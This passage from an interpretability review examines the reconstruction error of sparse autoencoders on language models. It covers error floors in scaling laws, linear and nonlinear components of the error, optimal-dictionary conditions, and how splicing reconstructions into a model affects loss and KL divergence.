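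Other published figures for "dark matter" are even less comparable. Shi and colleagues set Templeton's result (at most 35% unexplained) and Engels's (22%) beside a figure of 39% that Anthropic published in 2025 for a dictionary of 10 million latents. The first two are shares of variance, but the third is the share of influence, measured over weighted paths, that ran through error terms in Anthropic's diagrams of a model's computation. The three figures therefore don't show the unexplained share falling and then rising. Anthropic's dictionary was also a *cross-layer transcoder*, which learns to predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing an activation as an SAE does.

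The share of influence that runs through error terms can also change a great deal without any change in width. With a separate transcoder for each layer and the same total number of latents, the share was 63%. The cross-layer version's lower share may be partly due to its shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer chances to pass through an error term.

### Limits of width and limits of data

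An SAE may lack a latent for a feature because it has run out of latents, or because the feature hardly ever appeared in its training data. Widening the SAE addresses only the first problem. Suppose a feature appears on one token in 10 million. If tokens were independent, a training set of 10 million activations would have about a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. For a set of 160 million, the chance would be about one in 9 million. Repeating a small set many times trains the SAE further on the features in that set but adds no new ones.

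To separate the two limits, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with an average of 32 active latents per token. They combined four widths, three lengths of training and eight amounts of unique data. They then fitted the explained variance (EV), which is one minus FVU, with the formula

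$$\mathrm{EV} = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}.$$

Here $D$ is the width and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of training activations, where a repeated activation counts for less than a new one. The second term is the loss from having too few latents, and the third is the loss from having too little data. $E_\infty$ is an upper limit on explained variance, so the error cannot fall below $1 - E_\infty$.

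These are the lowest shares of variance left unexplained at each width and training length:

| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 36.1% | 34.8% | 34.7% |
| 32,000 | 33.9% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| 64,000 | 33.5% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| 128,000 | 32.7% | 28.9% | 28.0% |

Going from 32,000 to 128,000 latents removed only 1.2 percentage points of error with the shortest training, but 3.9 with the longest. The last column rules out the floor of a little above 30% that a researcher might reasonably have reported from the first column alone. Doubling the training from 640 million tokens to 1.28 billion barely helped the narrowest SAEs, but still reduced the error of the widest by about a percentage point.

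The fitted ceiling on explained variance is 0.760, which corresponds to an error floor of 24%. The best SAE reached 0.7197, an error of 28%. According to the fitted constants, about two thirds of the gap comes from limited width and one third from limited data. As a modest test of extrapolation, Koriagin and colleagues fitted the law to the three narrower widths and used it to predict the results for 128,000 latents. The predictions were good for the longest training but less accurate for shorter training.

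This is better evidence than a curve that mixes undertrained SAEs with trained ones, but it still doesn't establish the floor. In the last column of the table, a plain power law through the errors at 16,000 and 128,000 latents misses the two values in between by about 0.4 percentage points, while the full law's typical error across all 96 SAEs is about 0.5 points. Koriagin and colleagues trained each SAE only once, so we can't tell how much of a difference that size is due to chance. They compared two versions of their law, but both included a ceiling.

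### What a fitted floor is a limit on

A fitted error floor applies only to one layer, one L0, one training method and one kind of text. For example, Koriagin and colleagues estimated that an infinitely wide SAE with 32 active latents and unlimited data would explain at most 76.0% of the variance. At the same layer, they trained a JumpReLU SAE with 32,000 latents that settled at about 100 active latents per token, and it explained slightly more, 76.3%.

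The error also depends on the layer, the text, the type of SAE and the size of the model. SAEs with 32,000 latents left 28.7% of the variance unexplained at layer 5 of the Llama model and 31.9% at layer 15. At layer 15, with 640 million training tokens, the share was about 33% on mathematical text and 28% on Python code. Gao and colleagues found that the error fell faster with width for TopK SAEs than for ReLU ones at the same L0. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and that the exponent was worse. A floor measured on one small open model may therefore be too low for a large one.

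In principle the error need not have a floor, since the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues imagined would have no error. A fitted floor therefore can't be a limit on all possible dictionaries. It may describe the dictionaries that current training methods produce, or how the error behaves over practical widths. Zaher and colleagues, who connect the floors to curvature in the activations, leave open whether the error persists at infinite width.

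The theory of superposition doesn't prove that the error has a floor either. The total interference between features in superposition has a known minimum, but Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't establish a floor for an SAE's error, because the result applies to reading features out with a linear map and an SAE's encoder is nonlinear. The result also depends on the number of features in the model, which is unknown, whereas widening an SAE changes only the number of latents.

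The first expectation has neither clearly failed nor clearly succeeded. Error keeps falling as width grows if training increases enough to match, but it falls slowly, and the best available fits level off well above a small noise level. Defenders of the linearity premise can still attribute the remaining error to insufficient training, and the Llama results show that this explanation is sometimes correct. The defense is respectable by Lakatos's standard because it predicts that longer training will lower the error most for the widest SAEs, as it did in those results.

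The same explanation has implications for an SAE with about two million latents, which Koriagin and colleagues did not train. At that width, a plain power law through their best results would leave about 21% of the variance unexplained, while their fitted law would leave about 25% even with unlimited data. Much larger SAEs have existed since 2024, including Anthropic's with 34 million latents and OpenAI's with 16 million. The two scaling studies from 2026 used much narrower ones, with up to 128,000 latents for Llama and about a million for Gemma.

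The amount of data doesn't look prohibitive either. In the Llama experiments, doubling an SAE's width roughly doubled the number of unique activations it could benefit from, which reached about 160 million at 128,000 latents. If that trend continued, an SAE with two million latents would need about 2.6 billion, far fewer than the 40 billion tokens Gao and colleagues used to train their largest SAE.

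## What the error is made of

If the premises of sparse dictionary learning hold, most of the error should consist of features too rare for the SAE to have learned. Researchers can't check this directly because they don't have a list of a model's true features. Engels and colleagues tested it indirectly, by measuring how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation. Such a map should often predict missing features well and the SAE's own mistakes poorly.

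### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage had 1,024 tokens, and they dropped the first 200, which left about 247,000 activations. They used 329 SAEs that other researchers had already trained, from Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama. For each SAE, they found the matrix $B$ and offset $c$ that minimise

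$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (Bx + c) - (x - \hat{x}) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The prediction $Bx + c$ is the *linear error*, and the rest of the error is the *nonlinear error*. The map was fitted on 150,000 activations and scored on the other 97,000 using $R^2$, the share of the variance in the error that the prediction accounts for.

A missing feature can produce purely linear error. Suppose a dictionary for the three-coordinate activations used earlier captures the first two coordinates and has no latent for the third. The error on every token is then $(0, 0, x_3)$. A linear map can reproduce this exactly by copying the third coordinate and setting the others to zero, so $R^2$ is 1 and there is no nonlinear error. The same is true of any number of missing features if their directions are perpendicular to every direction in the dictionary.

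A feature that the SAE has learned can produce error that is almost entirely nonlinear. Suppose a feature has strength 0, 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and its latent switches off below 1.5:

| Strength of the feature | Reconstruction | Error | Best linear prediction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |

The error rises and then falls, so the best straight line accounts for only about 7% of its variance. But the feature is linear and its direction is in the dictionary, so all of this nonlinear error comes from the SAE.

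An SAE can produce nonlinear error only because different latents are active on different tokens. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) explains that a TopK SAE's reconstruction is a linear function of the activation, plus an offset, as long as the same latents stay active. The error is then also linear plus an offset. The same is true of JumpReLU SAEs. "Nonlinear" therefore describes how the error depends on the activation. It doesn't imply that the model stores anything nonlinearly, although a nonlinear feature could be one reason the active latents change.

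### How much of the error is predictable

The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error vector, depending on the SAE. It predicted less for wider SAEs, as expected if linear error consists of missing features, because a wider dictionary has fewer features left to learn. It also predicted less for SAEs with higher L0.

Shi and colleagues point out that these percentages are averages of a separate $R^2$ for each coordinate, which can differ from the share of the total variance that the map predicts. Suppose the error has two coordinates, one with a variance of 9 and an $R^2$ of 0.1, and the other with a variance of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.9. The average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the map predicts only 1.8 of the total variance of 10, or 18%. The same caveat applies to Engels and colleagues' summary that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable.

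Shrinkage alone does not explain why a linear map can predict the error. If an SAE returned every activation at 90% of its proper length, the error would be one tenth of the activation, so a linear map could predict it even with no missing feature. But the predicted error would then point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5. The error would also have only 1% of the activation's squared length, whereas the SAEs with about 60 active latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B leave more than 20% of the variance unexplained. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but missing a perpendicular part with 20% of the squared length would by itself make a reconstruction about 11% too short, since $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that a direct measurement in Gemma Scope showed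 very little shrinkage.

The size of the error is even easier to predict than its direction. In a separate regression, a linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Engels and colleagues also attribute this to missing features. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength. If two features have strengths 2 and 3, the squared length is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. A linear function can produce all three values by extracting the two strengths from the activation, multiplying the first by 2 and the second by 3, and adding the results. The prediction is less accurate when a feature's strength varies. A feature with strengths 0, 1 and 3 contributes 0, 1 and 9 to the squared length, and no linear function of the strength fits all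 three.

To check this explanation, Engels and colleagues predicted the squared length of SAE reconstructions, whose features they knew. As they expected, the fitted function weighted each latent by roughly its average strength. They also tried predicting the size of the error from the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss. All of these did worse than the full activation, except token identity, which did better in the first few layers.

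Still, a predictable size is weak evidence of missing features. Suppose an SAE activates the wrong latents more often on computer code than on prose. Any direction in the activation that distinguishes code from prose would then help to predict the size of the error, even if no feature were missing. The size of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict than that of the linear error, which is more informative. This difference suggests that the two parts differ in composition, but it doesn't show what either contains.

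The error also lies mostly outside the largest component of many activations. In some models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, so a single direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, where this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. The SAEs reconstructed it so well that less than 0.3% of the error lay along it. In the remaining directions, they left 12% to 33% of the variance unexplained. The SAEs for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

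Delisle and Tan found that leaving out just the first token of each text cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens, which avoided at least some of this distortion.

### Wide and narrow SAEs fail on the same tokens

If the error consisted only of a few rare features per token, widening the dictionary should reduce the error more on some tokens than on others. Suppose two tokens have equally large errors, each caused by a different missing feature, and a wider SAE learns only one of those features. The error then disappears on one token and stays the same on the other.

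Engels and colleagues compared the errors of Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths, using those for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B that have about 60 active latents. For each pair of SAEs, they multiplied the narrower one's squared error on every token by a single constant and checked how well the result matched the wider one's squared error. It matched well, though less so for pairs that differed more in width. A wide SAE therefore does badly on mostly the same tokens as a narrow one, with somewhat smaller errors.

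This could happen even if all the error came from missing features. If each token had many of them, a wider SAE would learn some of the missing features on every token. It could also happen if each token had a fixed amount of error that no dictionary of this kind removes. Engels and colleagues split the errors on a sample of 100 tokens into linear and nonlinear parts. As the dictionary widened, the linear part shrank and the nonlinear part mostly stayed the same. Knowing the size of a narrow SAE's nonlinear error also slightly improved predictions of a wider SAE's total error, reducing the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

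The averages show the same pattern. In the curves fitted at layer 20, the nonlinear part stays at about 12% of the variance, so the whole decline in error comes from the linear part, which falls from 19% to 10% between 16,000 latents and about a million. Nonlinear error was also roughly constant at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, another middle layer. It fell somewhat with width at the four other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, although Gemma Scope has too few SAEs at those layers to measure the decline well.

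Nonlinear error fell as L0 rose. This is expected if the error comes from latents that switch off when their features are weak, because a higher L0 lets more weak features through. But a higher L0 should also reduce the error if it comes from a dense part of the activation, spread over too many directions for a few latents to capture.

### Whether nonlinear error can hide missing features

Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of linear features plus a dense part, which might be noise or nonlinear features. The error then has three components: the features the SAE hasn't learned, the dense part, and the error the SAE introduces when it reconstructs the features it has learned. They suggest that linear error is mostly missing features and the dense part, and that nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE. If they are right, most of the error that persists at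 the middle layers as dictionaries grow does not come from missing features.

To test this, Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error of an existing SAE and another on its nonlinear error. The existing SAE had 16,000 latents, with about 60 active per token, and its two errors were about equal in size, which made the comparison fair. If nonlinear error contains fewer features, an SAE should reconstruct it less well. The SAE trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59, compared with about 0.54 for the one trained on linear error. A language model then described each of 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used the description to predict when the latent was active. By this measure, the latents from nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

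Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The SAE trained on nonlinear error still explained about 41% of that error's variance, and its latents were nearly as interpretable as the others. But this doesn't prove that nonlinear error contains missing features. In the threshold example, the error appears whenever a feature already in the original dictionary is weakly present, and a new SAE could learn an easily described latent for those cases. The two parts of the error also had similar effects on the model, as each raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its own size.

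The regression can only separate the components if missing features show up as linear error. Engels and colleagues checked this on artificial activations with known contents. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations and passed them back through the same SAE. They deleted some of its latents to imitate missing features, added noise to the activations to imitate a dense part, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate introduced error. The regression estimated both kinds of noise well, with a correlation of 0.98 between the estimated dense part and the noise added to the activations, and 0.90 between the estimated introduced error and the noise added to the reconstructions.

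Engels and colleagues ran a second check, which failed. They made each artificial activation by summing about 100 features, drawn from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, and imitated the SAE by leaving some of the features out of the sum. With no added noise, the error consisted entirely of missing linear features, yet the linear map could not predict all of it. The unpredicted part was largest when they left out an intermediate number of features.

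A short calculation shows why. With far more features than dimensions, the directions of the missing features overlap with those of the learned ones, so no linear map can pick out one group without picking up some of the other. Suppose the missing features hold 20% of the variance, and both groups are spread evenly over all directions. The best linear prediction of the error is then simply 20% of the activation. This recovers a fifth of the missing part, leaving four fifths of it, and wrongly includes a fifth of the learned part. The unpredicted variance is

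$$0.8^2 \times 0.2 + 0.2^2 \times 0.8 = 0.16 .$$

So 16 of the 20 percentage points count as nonlinear error, even though every feature is linear and the SAE has introduced no error of its own. In general, if missing features hold a share $f$ of the variance, the nonlinear error is $f(1-f)$, which is largest when $f$ is one half, in line with the failed check.

Engels and colleagues suspect that random directions are a poor substitute for a language model's features, and their own measurements support this. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the narrowest SAE leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, so the formula gives a nonlinear error of 0.31 × 0.69, or about 21%, compared with a measured figure of about 12%. The formula also implies a decline to about 17% at a million latents, but the measured nonlinear error stayed flat. Overlap between random directions therefore doesn't explain the measurements.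 But the check that succeeded used only features that the SAE had already learned, which may be the easiest to separate. The real case could lie between the two checks, with missing features making up an unknown share of the nonlinear error.

Linear error need not consist of missing features either, because the dense part could also be linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues add that predictable structure may not consist of interpretable features. Linear error does shrink as the dictionary widens, which is better evidence for missing features because a wider dictionary learns more features. Missing features therefore probably make up a substantial part of the error at layer 20. By the same fits, however, about 6% of the variance is linear error that would remain at any width, which Engels and colleagues would attribute to the dense part.

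*Resurrecting the Salmon* reports the same regressions on medical text, again at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. SAEs trained only on medical text left a smaller error than Gemma Scope SAEs, and a linear map could predict less of that error. Both results would be expected if the medical SAEs had learned more of the features in medical text. But the study doesn't test the doubtful step, which is the assumption that the remaining error is nonlinear in a meaningful sense.

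### Predicting the error from earlier parts of the model

If nonlinear error comes from something real in the model's computation, other parts of the model might contain traces of it. The layer-20 activation is the sum of the previous layer's activation, the attention output and the MLP output. Engels and colleagues took existing SAEs for these three components and used a linear map to predict the layer-20 error from each SAE's reconstruction. The reconstructions predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and between 6% and 10% of the total error.

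The layer-20 SAE's own reconstruction predicted far more of the nonlinear error, about 50%, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. By definition,

$$\text{nonlinear error} = x - \hat{x} - (Bx + c),$$

so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is part of the quantity it is supposed to predict. Some correlation between them is therefore to be expected, whatever the error consists of.

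The figures for earlier components don't have this problem. They also can't come from any linear function of the layer-20 activation, because the regression that defines nonlinear error has already removed everything such a function could predict, apart from small differences between the data used for fitting and for scoring. One possible explanation is that the earlier SAEs capture features that the model then transforms nonlinearly. A less interesting one is that SAEs at neighbouring layers tend to drop weak features on the same tokens, so one SAE's output partly predicts the other's error. Each of these components leaves at least 86% of the nonlinear error unpredicted. The nonlinear error is also hard to blame on a poor choice of active latents, since a stronger encoder left it almost unchanged.

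### What an optimal dictionary can leave in its error

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that an SAE cannot always learn the common features cleanly and leave out the others. The expectation that the error consists of rare features assumes that it does. The paper studies an idealised dictionary that minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty. This dictionary has no encoder, so every latent takes its best possible strength on every token.

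Suppose some feature is missing from this dictionary. The dictionary could represent a little of it by making an existing latent more active whenever the feature is present. This would reduce the error if the directions of the latent and the feature are similar, but it could also increase the penalty. If the gain exceeds the cost for any latent, the dictionary was not optimal. To state the condition, let the missing feature have direction $u$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $s$ be its strength on each token minus its average strength. For every latent with direction $w$, the feature can stay in the error only if

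$$\lambda \min s \;\le\; -\sigma^2 \cos(w, u) \;\le\; \lambda \max s ,$$

where the minimum and maximum are taken over the tokens on which that latent is off, and $2\lambda$ is the weight of the L1 penalty. A heavier penalty widens the range and lets more patterns stay in the error.

For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and a feature is present at strength 1 on 10% of tokens, so that $s$ is either 0.9 or −0.1 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.09. If the feature sometimes appears while a given latent is off, the condition allows any cosine similarity between them from −1 to about 0.11, so the feature can stay in the error unless its direction is too similar to the latent's. But if the feature appears only when the latent is on, then $s$ is always −0.1 while the latent is off, and the condition allows only a cosine similarity of about 0.11, which the feature is very unlikely to have.

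Dorrell gives the example of a dictionary with a latent for dogs but none for labradors. Since every labrador is a dog, the labrador feature never appears while the dog latent is off. An optimal dictionary will therefore mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two features are perpendicular in the model. But a rare feature that occurs independently of everything in the dictionary can stay in the error intact. So even if the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true, rare subtypes of familiar concepts will partly appear as distortions of existing latents, and researchers who search the error for missing features should not expect to find these subtypes there cleanly.

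The penalty also creates error. Dorrell shows that even with unlimited latents, the optimal dictionary leaves an error of length $\lambda$ on every activation that lies further than $\lambda$ from the dictionary's offset. Reducing the error further would increase the penalty by more than it lowered the reconstruction loss. This error has the same length regardless of the activation's length, so it is not in general a linear function of the activation.

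To test the condition, Dorrell used SAEs with 768 to 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with an L1 penalty. Their training data was OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. For each latent and each of the 50 largest directions in the error, he calculated the smallest $\lambda$ that would satisfy the condition and divided it by the $\lambda$ used in training. A ratio above 1 means the error contains a pattern an optimal dictionary would have partly absorbed. The highest ratio for each SAE was between 0.19 and 0.35 on OpenWebText, on another web collection, and on English, German and French Wikipedia. On the Pile it was between 0.45 and 0.81.

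On computer code, the highest ratios ranged from 1.0 to 1.9. The widest SAE was borderline, with four latents over the limit by 1% to 5%. The SAE with 768 latents failed clearly, with 18 latents over the limit by up to a factor of 1.9. All of these latents were aligned with the largest direction in the error on code, which ran from the spaces used for indentation to fragments of variable names. On code, between 60% and 100% of their activity was on whitespace. On web text, most of them responded to formatting or to the odd bytes that encode curly quotation marks. The error on code therefore contained a definite pattern that the dictionaries could have used, but training on web pages had done little to reward learning it.

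Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary. The SAEs passed on German and French as easily as on English, even though their largest errors were bigger on those languages and their training data contained little of either. Dorrell also derived the condition for the L1 penalty, which the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs in Engels and colleagues' study don't use. The result on code is still a clear case of error that a dictionary trained on different text could partly remove.

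## How much performance a model loses when reconstructions replace its activations

If the premises of sparse dictionary learning hold, leaving out the error should barely harm a model's predictions on ordinary text, and the harm should shrink as the dictionary grows. Researchers test this by *splicing*, which means running the model as usual up to some layer, replacing each token's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and letting the later layers finish the computation. The harm does generally shrink as dictionaries grow, but whether it is small depends on how it is measured, and the most common measure greatly understates it.

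### Splice cost and "loss recovered"

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this over a text and measure it in nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, since $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. At 3 nats, the figure is 5%. The *splice cost* is the rise in loss that splicing causes:

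$$\Delta = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

A cost of 0.1 nats means that the spliced model typically gives the right token about 10% less probability than the original did.

Many papers turn the cost into a percentage called *loss recovered*. They measure the loss a third time after wiping out the activation, usually by setting every coordinate to zero, and compute

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}} .$$

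If the original model has a loss of 2, the spliced model 3 and the ablated model 13, the SAE recovers $1 - 1/11$, or about 91%, of the loss. But the spliced model typically gives the right token only 37% of the probability that the original gave it. The score is high because the ablated model is a very poor baseline. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model destroys everything the model has computed about the text. Even a program that ignored the text and gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a lower loss than the ablated model, 10.8, and would score about 20%.

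Gao and colleagues make the same objection and report that their SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4 by this measure. A milder baseline replaces each activation with the average activation. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline to test SAEs on four models with about a billion parameters each. The SAEs recovered 96.3% of the loss on average and explained 83% of the variance. Loss-recovered scores from the two baselines can't be compared with each other.

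When loss recovered is close to 100%, a small difference in the score can mean a large relative difference in how much the reconstructions increase the model's loss. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered for SAEs with 64,000 latents on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. One SAE trained on the full data scored 98.9%, and another trained on a hundredth as much scored 98.4%. If both scores used the same baseline, the second SAE's reconstructions increased the loss about one and a half times as much as the first's.

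Loss can also miss changes in the predictions altogether. Suppose a model gives the right token 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%, and splicing swaps the last two probabilities. The loss stays exactly the same. To detect such changes, researchers use the KL divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the spliced probabilities $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

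which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the example it is 0.42 nats. For judging whether a reconstruction preserves what the model does, KL divergence is the better measure, because it compares the spliced model with the original and not with the text.

FVU does not determine either quantity. Ognev and colleagues found that the SAEs for Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2 explained almost the same share of variance, 80.7% and 81.2%. But splicing in the reconstructions changed Llama-3.2's predictions much more, with a KL divergence of 0.40, compared with 0.26 for OLMo-2.

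### Splice cost in units of training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed comparing a spliced model with smaller training runs. A language model's loss falls predictably as the computation used in pretraining, the main stage of training, increases. One can therefore work out how much pretraining an ordinary model would need to match the spliced model's loss.

This changes the picture because loss falls so slowly with compute. Suppose that the loss approaches 1.7 nats as compute grows, and that the part above 1.7 shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is the compute. These constants are only for illustration, but they give:

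| Original loss | Splice cost | Compute that would give the spliced loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.12 | 56% of the original |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | 11% of the original |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.006% of the original |

The same increase in loss from splicing in reconstructions cancels the benefit of far more training compute in the better model, because its last tenth of a nat of improvement took much more compute to achieve. The last row is the earlier example, where the SAE "recovered" 91% of the loss.

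In 2024, Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their largest SAE, and the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By this measure, the third expectation clearly failed for that SAE, even though it was one of the largest anyone had trained and replaced the activations at only one layer.

The measure requires a scaling curve for the model's family, which outsiders rarely have. It also compares a spliced GPT-4 to a model trained with a tenth of the compute, although each may have abilities the other lacks. And it heavily penalizes any imperfect description of a strong model, so an SAE could capture most of the features and still lose most of the compute. The measure is a good corrective to a score of 98.2%, but it doesn't give the share of the model's features that the SAE has missed.

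### Splice costs of recent SAEs

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate TopK SAE for each layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 16,384 latents and 64 active. Replacing activations with reconstructions raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.07 nats at the fourth layer, by less than 0.13 at each of the first twelve, and by 0.39 at the last. A typical correct token therefore loses between 7% and 32% of its probability. Massive activations can account for part of such an increase, and Delisle and Tan reduced it by up to 44% by handling the dominant direction separately.

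Figures for the largest open SAEs are harder to find. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs with up to a million latents for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, but it plots the increase in loss from splicing in reconstructions without giving numbers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, describes the SAEs' widths, L0 and training but doesn't report this increase. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports scores of 99.1% to 99.3% for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Qwen3-8B, but it uses a scale like loss recovered, which doesn't show the increase in nats. *Gemma Scope 2* lists as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

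The available results mostly support the expectation that models lose less performance when the dictionary is wider. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, the performance loss follows a power law in the reconstruction error as the dictionary widens. If that relationship continued and the error had a floor, the performance loss would have one too. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. When they spliced SAEs into Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved performance less reliably than dictionaries of 16,000 for attention outputs. They suggest that the wider dictionary breaks stable features into less consistent pieces.

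He and colleagues also compared SAEs with about 80 and 160 active latents. The extra latents barely changed the share of variance explained, but generally reduced the performance lost when reconstructions replaced the activations. This counts against an assumption behind the third expectation, that features which add little to the variance also add little to the output. The small part of the activation that those latents captured evidently affected the model's output more than its size would suggest.

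The performance loss also depends on which activations the SAE replaces. McDougall and colleagues found that models consistently lost more performance when SAEs replaced the residual stream than when they replaced the outputs of MLP or attention blocks, although FVU was similar. This is unsurprising, since a block's output is only one contribution to the residual stream. But in the Qwen model, He and colleagues found attention outputs the hardest to replace. The two groups used different models and recorded attention outputs on different sides of the block's final linear map, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

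### Comparing the error with random changes

Any change to an activation might disturb the later layers, so a drop in performance after substituting a reconstruction doesn't by itself show that the SAE left out something important. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small, in an experiment that Engels and colleagues discuss. He compared the effect of substituting each reconstruction with that of substituting a random point at the same distance from the original activation. For the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence over 2 million tokens.

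Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Nor did errors accumulating across tokens, because reconstructions still did more than twice as much damage as random points when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation. Many reconstructions were no worse than random points, while others were far worse. For attention outputs, the gap was small or absent, with ratios of 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that SAEs might be missing important parts of what the model represents.

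Two replies later that year, one by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel and the other by Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, changed the baseline by moving each activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared with this change.

The choice of baseline matters because most random directions in a high-dimensional activation space have little effect on the model's output. Suppose GPT-2's activations varied along only 50 of their 768 dimensions, and later layers ignored the rest. On average, a random change would have only 50/768 of its squared length, about 7%, in those 50 dimensions, while a change from one real activation towards another would lie entirely within them. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared length within those dimensions, so the realistic change would have about 15 times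 the effect of a random change of the same length. An SAE's reconstruction can therefore do worse than a random point at the same distance from the original activation, even if the SAE's errors aren't pathological.

The replies remove the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, but Gurnee's finding that the errors do more harm than random noise still holds. That finding matters for whether the floor in the scaling laws is noise that the model doesn't use. If most of the error were noise spread evenly over all directions, splicing in the reconstructions should have done about as much harm as a random change, but in GPT-2's residual stream it did several times more. Missing features would produce this result, since they lie along directions in which real activations vary, but so would mistakes by the SAE, such as activating a latent for something that isn't there.

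Engels and colleagues found a similar result for both the linear and the nonlinear error in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the layer 20 activations with SAE reconstructions, added either the linear or the nonlinear error back, and measured how much of the lost performance this recovered. Each part recovered about as much as its size predicted, whether size was measured by average length or by the variance it restored, though the linear error perhaps recovered a little more.

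The nonlinear error at that layer hardly shrinks as dictionaries widen. Adding it back improves the model's performance, so this persistent error does harm. It could come from something in the activation that the SAE can't represent or from the SAE's own mistakes. The experiment can't separate these two sources, because adding back the error corrects both.

### Training SAEs on the model's output

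Ordinary SAE training does not use the model's output, so one way to reduce the performance lost when reconstructions replace activations is to include that output in the training objective. Braun and colleagues (2024) did this with *end-to-end* SAEs. They ran the rest of the model on each reconstruction during training and adjusted the SAE to keep the predictions close to the original ones. This takes a lot of compute because every training step has to pass through the language model's later layers. Karvonen (2025) proposed training the SAE in the ordinary way and using the model's output only in a short fine-tuning phase at the end.

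McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs in this way, minimising

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where MSE is the squared reconstruction error. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the KL divergence to the size of the reconstruction error, so that $\beta$ alone sets their relative weight. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant, since otherwise the divergence would cancel out of the formula.

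Zeng and colleagues took an SAE for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that badly distorted the model's output, froze its encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder with a similar objective. The KL divergence fell by 80%. Fine-tuning changed the dictionary's directions, but the encoder still computed the same latents from each activation. Much of the distortion therefore came from how the decoder reconstructed activations from those latents, not from a failure to detect the right features.

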